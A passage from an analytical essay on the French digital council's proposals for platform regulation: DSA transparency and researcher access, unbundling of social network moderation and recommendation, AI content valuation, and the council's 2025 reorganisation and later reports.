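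The DSA only partly met the request for transparent and adjustable recommendations. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use, and why some count for more than others. If users have a choice of systems, they must be able to switch easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not use profiling, such as a chronological feed. This is well short of a right for users to configure their own feed, since the company designs the alternative and may offer only one.

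A company can offer the limited choice that Article 38 requires and still design its app so that few people keep it. Facebook and Instagram users could select a feed without profiling, but the apps returned them to the personalised one when they moved to another section or reopened the app. On 2 October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice, in a case brought by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom.

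The DSA gives researchers broader access to data than the council had asked for, because access is not limited to elections. Under Article 40, very large platforms must let eligible researchers use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks. Researchers vetted by a national authority can also request internal data. They could do so only from 29 October 2025, once detailed rules were in force, so for the law's first two years outside researchers had to rely on public data.

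Companies made even the public data difficult to obtain. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. On 5 December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for obstructing researchers' access to public data, using misleading blue "verified" badges and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements.

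The council deserves little credit for these articles. The Commission's draft of December 2020, published six months before the dossier on false information, already contained risk assessments, an option for recommendations without profiling, and data access for researchers. Only the 2019 position came early enough to have influenced the draft, but in it the council called for regulation of "systems" without describing any of these mechanisms.

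## Opening social networks to outside services, and the turn to AI

In 2020 the Conseil national du numérique asked how dissatisfied users could leave a social network without losing touch with friends. By 2024 it was more interested in how to improve things for users who stay. Its *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* (February 2024) argues that users should be able to choose who ranks and moderates what they see.

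The text was a contribution to the *états généraux de l'information*, a national consultation on information and public debate. It followed a hearing of the economist Joëlle Toledano and the philosopher Anne Alombert, both council members, and the secretary general, Jean Cattan. It carries the council's name but records no vote by the members, so it may not have the standing of a plenary opinion.

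### A network as a set of functions

The owner of a social network usually supplies all of its functions, including the search tool, moderation and the recommender system. The council argued that these functions are separate, though companies present them as a single block, and that each could be its own market. Unbundling (*dégroupage*) would require the owner to let third parties supply some of them. The term comes from telecoms, where France Télécom had to let rival operators serve customers over its copper lines.

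Suppose Claire stays on network A, where her friends are. Interoperability would let her write to people on network B. Unbundling would let a newspaper or a university rank her feed on A, and let another company filter out insults.

The council's main example was X, whose transparency reports showed that fewer than 100 people moderated its French-language content. The council reasoned that if outside companies could offer moderation on X, even a small firm could compete with X's own moderation. The firm could charge for the service or spread its costs by working on several networks at once.

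The number of moderators is a rough measure, since the quality of moderation also depends on software and on how much people post. The council did not discuss one limit of the example. A service Claire chooses can hide abuse from her, but people who do not use it will still see the abuse. If someone publishes her address, she needs X to remove the post. Outside moderation could therefore add to X's own work but not replace it.

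The council listed five ways to open a network, which give outsiders progressively more access:

- The owner offers more choice itself, beyond the feed without profiling that the DSA already requires. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets users choose among many feeds.
- Users install browser extensions that change what a page displays. The association Tournesol has one that adds its own recommendations to YouTube. Platforms' terms of use limit such tools, so the council wanted rules to protect them.
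- Outside software sits between the network and the user and adds functions such as ranking or moderation. Researchers call this "middleware".
- Developers build complete alternative apps, as they did for Twitter and Reddit until the two companies sharply raised the price of access to their programming interfaces.
- The law establishes a principle of access to some of the network's resources, which is unbundling in the full sense.

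The council looked for support in both European laws. It read the duty to reduce systemic risks in Article 35 of the DSA as allowing remedies as extensive as changes to recommendation algorithms, and it cited the DMA's review clause on interoperability. But a company can change its algorithm and still be the only one to supply it, and the review clause concerned exchanges between networks. The council described the two laws as a basis for going further, which suggests that it knew unbundling would need new legislation. The Commission's decision in April 2026 not to extend interoperability to social networks made the DMA route less promising.

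### Why the position changed

The 2020 opinion advised the government to examine data portability before considering even a minimal duty of interoperability. In 2024 the council no longer doubted that social networks should open to outside services. It still wanted a study first, this time of who earns what from the content on the networks, so that a regulator could set the terms of access.

This is partly because the council's membership had mostly changed in 2021. The emphasis on economic regulation fits Toledano's field, while the criticism of recommender systems is close to Alombert's work. But the individual parts of the text are unsigned, so Toledano's personal influence cannot be measured.

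According to the Conseil national du numérique, unbundling had already come up in its national consultation on platforms. The consultation's summary on competition appeared in May 2020, two months before the cautious opinion. Maria Luisa Stasi, of the free-speech organisation Article 19, later developed the proposal, and the council published an interview with her about it in November 2023.

New evidence also came from Twitter and Reddit, whose price rises showed how easily an owner could shut out established outside apps, and from Bluesky, which showed that a network could let users choose their recommendations. None of this showed that many people would use that choice, or that disinformation would fall if they did.

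Cattan suggested another reason in June 2025, at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs* (2025). He said the council's 2022 report on the attention economy had allowed it to approach economic regulation through its effects on society. This is probably the best explanation. Unbundling is a weak remedy for the network effect, because Claire still depends on A. It makes more sense as a way to change what A's owner shows her.

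### What content is worth to an AI company

In the same contribution, the council applied its economic argument to generative AI. It feared that a few companies would capture the value of content that many others produce, as it believed had happened with social networks and search engines.

The German publisher Axel Springer had negotiated a deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the *New York Times* had sued OpenAI. Other publishers had opted out, formally refusing to let AI companies use their content until they were offered acceptable terms. The council worried that such refusals would deprive AI services of French and European material, while rich American companies bought what they needed or waited for slow courts to rule.

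Many rights holders wanted AI companies to disclose what they had trained their models on. The council considered this insufficient, because disclosure can help establish that a company owes money but not how much. A publisher might learn that a model's training data included ten thousand of its articles and still not know whether the model would be worse without them. Nobody could say how much a good answer depended on the amount of data, its quality, the computing power or the design of the model. Data for initial training also serves a different purpose from data for later refinement, and services that search the web constantly need new articles.

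For the same reason, the council thought it made little sense to fix methods of payment while business models were still forming. It expected such rules to favour the companies with the most money. It instead proposed a trusted body that would commission research and develop ways to measure what information contributes. Inria, the national computing research institute, could support it, preferably with European partners. In the meantime, publishers would suspend their opt-outs in return for "a form of guarantee", because researchers could not otherwise observe how AI services use the content in real conditions.

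That guarantee is the weak point of the plan, since the council did not specify what it would contain. The opt-out is much of a publisher's bargaining power, and a publisher unhappy with the results could not easily undo a model's training on its articles. The precedent the council cited could also put publishers off. The council noted that the press had eventually obtained payments from search engines and social networks for the use of its articles, but that these were apparently small and agreed in complete secrecy. This is a good argument for independent measurement, but also a reason for publishers to want a firm promise before giving anything up.

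### Chatbots and social networks

The council also saw chatbots as a possible outside service for social networks. Perplexity, an AI search company, already let users ask its chatbot specifically about content from YouTube and Reddit. The maker of the Rabbit R1, a pocket device announced in January 2024, promised an AI that would learn how the owner used apps and then operate them on request. Claire might eventually stop opening A and instead ask a chatbot to summarise what people there were saying about an election, leave out the insults and put her conversations from several networks in one place.

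This would give her more control than any settings menu, but only if the chatbot had access to the networks. The council feared that each large company would instead connect its own chatbot to its own network and shut others out. It pointed to Grok, X's chatbot, which was offered to subscribers of the network's most expensive plan. It also wrote that the companies behind the dominant networks were the ones developing the most widely used language models. This was only partly true, since OpenAI did not own a dominant network. X has since moved further in the direction the council described by adopting a recommender system based on Grok.

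The council's alternative was to defend interconnection between all social networks and all chatbots. The council did not explain which company would pay for the connection or how a chatbot should treat posts people had shared only with friends.

### Recommendation by citizens

Alombert developed the case for unbundling in a note, *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*. The Conseil national du numérique (2024) announced it on 28 March as "a publication by Anne Alombert", and its more detailed proposals are hers. She objects to ideas then in the news, such as banning smartphones in some public places or rationing people's daily data. She thinks the state should limit the power of platforms before it limits the behaviour of citizens.

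Alombert argued that although anyone can publish on a social network, a few companies decide what others see. Their recommender systems favour posts that provoke reactions, and fake accounts can generate those reactions automatically. She expected generative AI to make this worse by producing false information and fake accounts in bulk. She also argued that language models, which predict likely sequences of words, reinforce dominant tendencies and cannot produce anything truly original. She weakened this last claim by recalling the surprising moves the program AlphaGo used to beat the best Go players. But her proposal does not depend on the claim, because popularity can be manipulated whether or not language models can be original.

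Alombert wanted recommender systems to use people's considered judgements instead of their clicks. On Tournesol's platform, people who have watched a video rate it on criteria such as clarity, reliability and the importance of the subject, and an algorithm turns the ratings into recommendations. A video with very few views can therefore rank highly. Newspapers, universities, political parties or groups of enthusiasts could each run a system with its own published criteria. A jazz lover might choose one based on musicians' ratings. A reader interested in politics could choose between systems as she now does between the conservative *Le Figaro* and the left-wing *L'Humanité*, and would know who was recommending what.

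Alombert argues that even when people follow accounts whose taste they trust, other material crowds out those accounts' posts, and creators must still imitate whatever the main algorithm favours. The argument is convincing, because following an account does not change how the platform ranks everything else.

Alombert is less convincing on the motives of the people doing the rating. She writes that they have no inherent interest in capturing attention and simply want to recommend the best content or persuade others of their views. But a political party that wants to persuade has good reason to organise its supporters' ratings. Citizens' ratings would need protection against such campaigns, just as clicks do. People might also choose only systems that match their views. Alombert answers that readers who know the source can be more critical and can alternate between sources.

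### Privacy, cost, liability and demand

Privacy is the most obvious difficulty with unbundling. An outside service that personalises Claire's feed may want to know what she reads and whom she knows. Alombert cites Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of 87 million Facebook users, as an example of manipulation through targeting. The case also shows the risk of outside access, because the data left Facebook through a third party's app. The council listed privacy among the conditions for opening networks but proposed no specific safeguards. Systems like Tournesol's partly avoid the problem because they can rank public videos using volunteers' ratings, without Claire's browsing history, but a service that moderated her private messages would be much more intrusive.

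The council admitted that unbundling would cost money, and that users might have to accept more advertising, do volunteer work or pay an extra charge. Alombert suggests compensating the networks in some cases, as in telecoms, at prices that small services can afford. An independent authority would set the terms, and a judge could review them. The comparison with telecoms is limited because a social network's main loss would be advertising revenue, which is harder for a regulator to estimate than the cost of maintaining a copper line. The council therefore tied the proposal to independent measurement.

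Alombert argues that unbundling would reduce companies' liability, which gives them a reason to accept it. If they no longer controlled recommendation, they would mainly have to ensure that content was legal. She adds that companies which deny being publishers should not impose an editorial line through their algorithms. But someone must still be held responsible if an outside recommender system steers a teenager towards videos about self-harm. The DSA's duties on systemic risk apply only to very large platforms, so they would not cover a small recommendation service. Alombert accepts that newcomers could be as harmful as the present companies, and wants governments to penalise exploitative business models and support services in the public interest. Those measures would help, but they would not settle who is liable for an outside service's recommendations.

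It is also uncertain how many people want to choose. Marie-Laure Denis, president of the data-protection authority CNIL, told the TikTok inquiry that two-thirds of the users her agency had questioned felt trapped by the app and would prefer other platforms. This is evidence of dissatisfaction, but not of a wish to choose TikTok's algorithm. At the same hearing, Gilles Babinet, the council's co-chair, said that nobody takes the time to adjust cookie settings, so everyone clicks "accept". He concluded that the law should have required a single lasting choice, probably in the browser. If he is right, unbundling would need equally simple controls, and most people might still keep the owner's default.

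### The TikTok hearing

Babinet and Cattan testified under oath on 2 June 2025 to an Assemblée nationale inquiry into TikTok's psychological effects on minors. Babinet said that social networks in their current form were incompatible with a healthy democracy. Cattan wanted the state to treat them as infrastructure on which companies, associations and public services could build, and to open up the dominant ones, as it had done with telecoms networks.

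Cattan said that data portability worked poorly because it left users to move their own data. He proposed requiring the new network to ensure that users lost nothing in the move, as in telecoms, and cited HelloQuitX, a project that helps people leave X, as proof that this was feasible. Babinet complained that Meta supplied people's data in a compressed file that was useless without technical skill. The council's officers offered these individual examples rather than the systematic review that the 2020 opinion had recommended.

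According to the Assemblée nationale, Cattan asked for both "horizontal" interoperability, between networks, and "vertical" interoperability, between a network and the services that plug into it, which is close to unbundling. He said Bodyguard, a French company that already filters content on social networks, deserved wider access to those networks' interfaces. He also wanted public money for open protocols and alternative recommendation services, and thought the European Commission should organise the opening of networks instead of only checking how companies assess their own risks.

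The inquiry's rapporteur, Laure Miller, asked about banning social networks for children under 15. Babinet thought such a ban would imply that the networks were safe for everyone older, and compared it to treating cigarettes as dangerous only for children. Cattan was open to age checks but did not want them to replace structural reform. He personally believed a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice left France room to take measures against particular platforms. That was a change of emphasis from 2019, when the council had preferred European rules to national ones.

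Miller also asked what part the council had played in the DSA. Cattan cited its reports since 2014, informal exchanges with ministers' offices and a monthly meeting of ministries on platforms. He said the economy ministry led the negotiations. He did not name any provision that came from the council, so his account is evidence of regular access but not of a specific influence on the text.

### The council for AI and digital affairs

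Ten days after the hearing, the ministry responsible for digital affairs announced that the council would get a new name and new presidents, according to a report carried by Ground News (2025). A decree of 4 September 2025 made it the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, and an order of 8 September appointed its members. The renamed council's *Note d'intention*, its programme for 2025–2027, gives the official reason for the change, which was to "fully embrace" the AI and digital revolution. It does not criticise the old council's positions on platforms.

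Legally, the government amended the 2017 decree instead of creating a new body. The new council is still advisory, and its members are still unpaid. The Conseil de l’IA et du numérique's *The AI and Digital Council* describes two co-chairs and fifteen other members, including four parliamentarians and three representatives of other public advisory bodies. The council's missions include helping to develop France's positions in Europe. The co-chairs are Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency. The member directory, the Conseil de l’IA et du numérique's *Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique*, does not include Babinet, Toledano or Alombert.

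The new programme still addresses the attention economy, reliable information and market concentration, and it gives priority to protecting children online. It gives more space than the February 2024 text to AI's effects on work and to France's technological independence. It does not mention interoperability or unbundling.

Some of the people behind the earlier ideas joined a commission on generative AI, which the digital minister asked the council to set up in February 2026. Its nine members included Toledano, as well as Célia Zolynski and Marc Faddoul, whom the 2024 contribution had named among those exploring ways to give users more control. After 55 hearings, the commission published the Conseil de l’IA et du numérique's report, *Protéger sans empêcher*, on 10 November 2026. The report warns that the attention economy could give way to an "economy of cognition", in which companies make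 money from how people think as well as from what they look at.

Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) summarises several of the report's eighteen recommendations. One is that experts from several disciplines should assess the risks of a generative AI system before a company can release it to the public. The commission also wanted strict limits, from the design stage, on systems that flatter users or imitate humans excessively. Its starting point was that users and those around them should not bear the burden of protection. This agrees with Alombert's view that the state should act on companies first, but it favours safer design more than a choice of suppliers. Xinhua's partial summary does not mention unbundling.

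The successor council has moved further from its predecessor's 2024 position, which was to measure the value of content before deciding how to pay for it. *IA et droit d'auteur* (Burnod, 2026) reported on 24 November 2026 that the council had published a roadmap towards a licensing market, in which AI companies would pay for permission to use works. The council said that current law could not provide both legal certainty for companies and effective protection for culture.

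In January 2026 the telecoms regulator, Arcep, made a proposal closer to the open connections of 2024. It recommended interoperability and open protocols for generative AI, to stop AI services from gradually locking users in (Arcep, 2026). Arcep had been asking for interoperability between large platforms since 2020, so it did not need to take the idea from the council.
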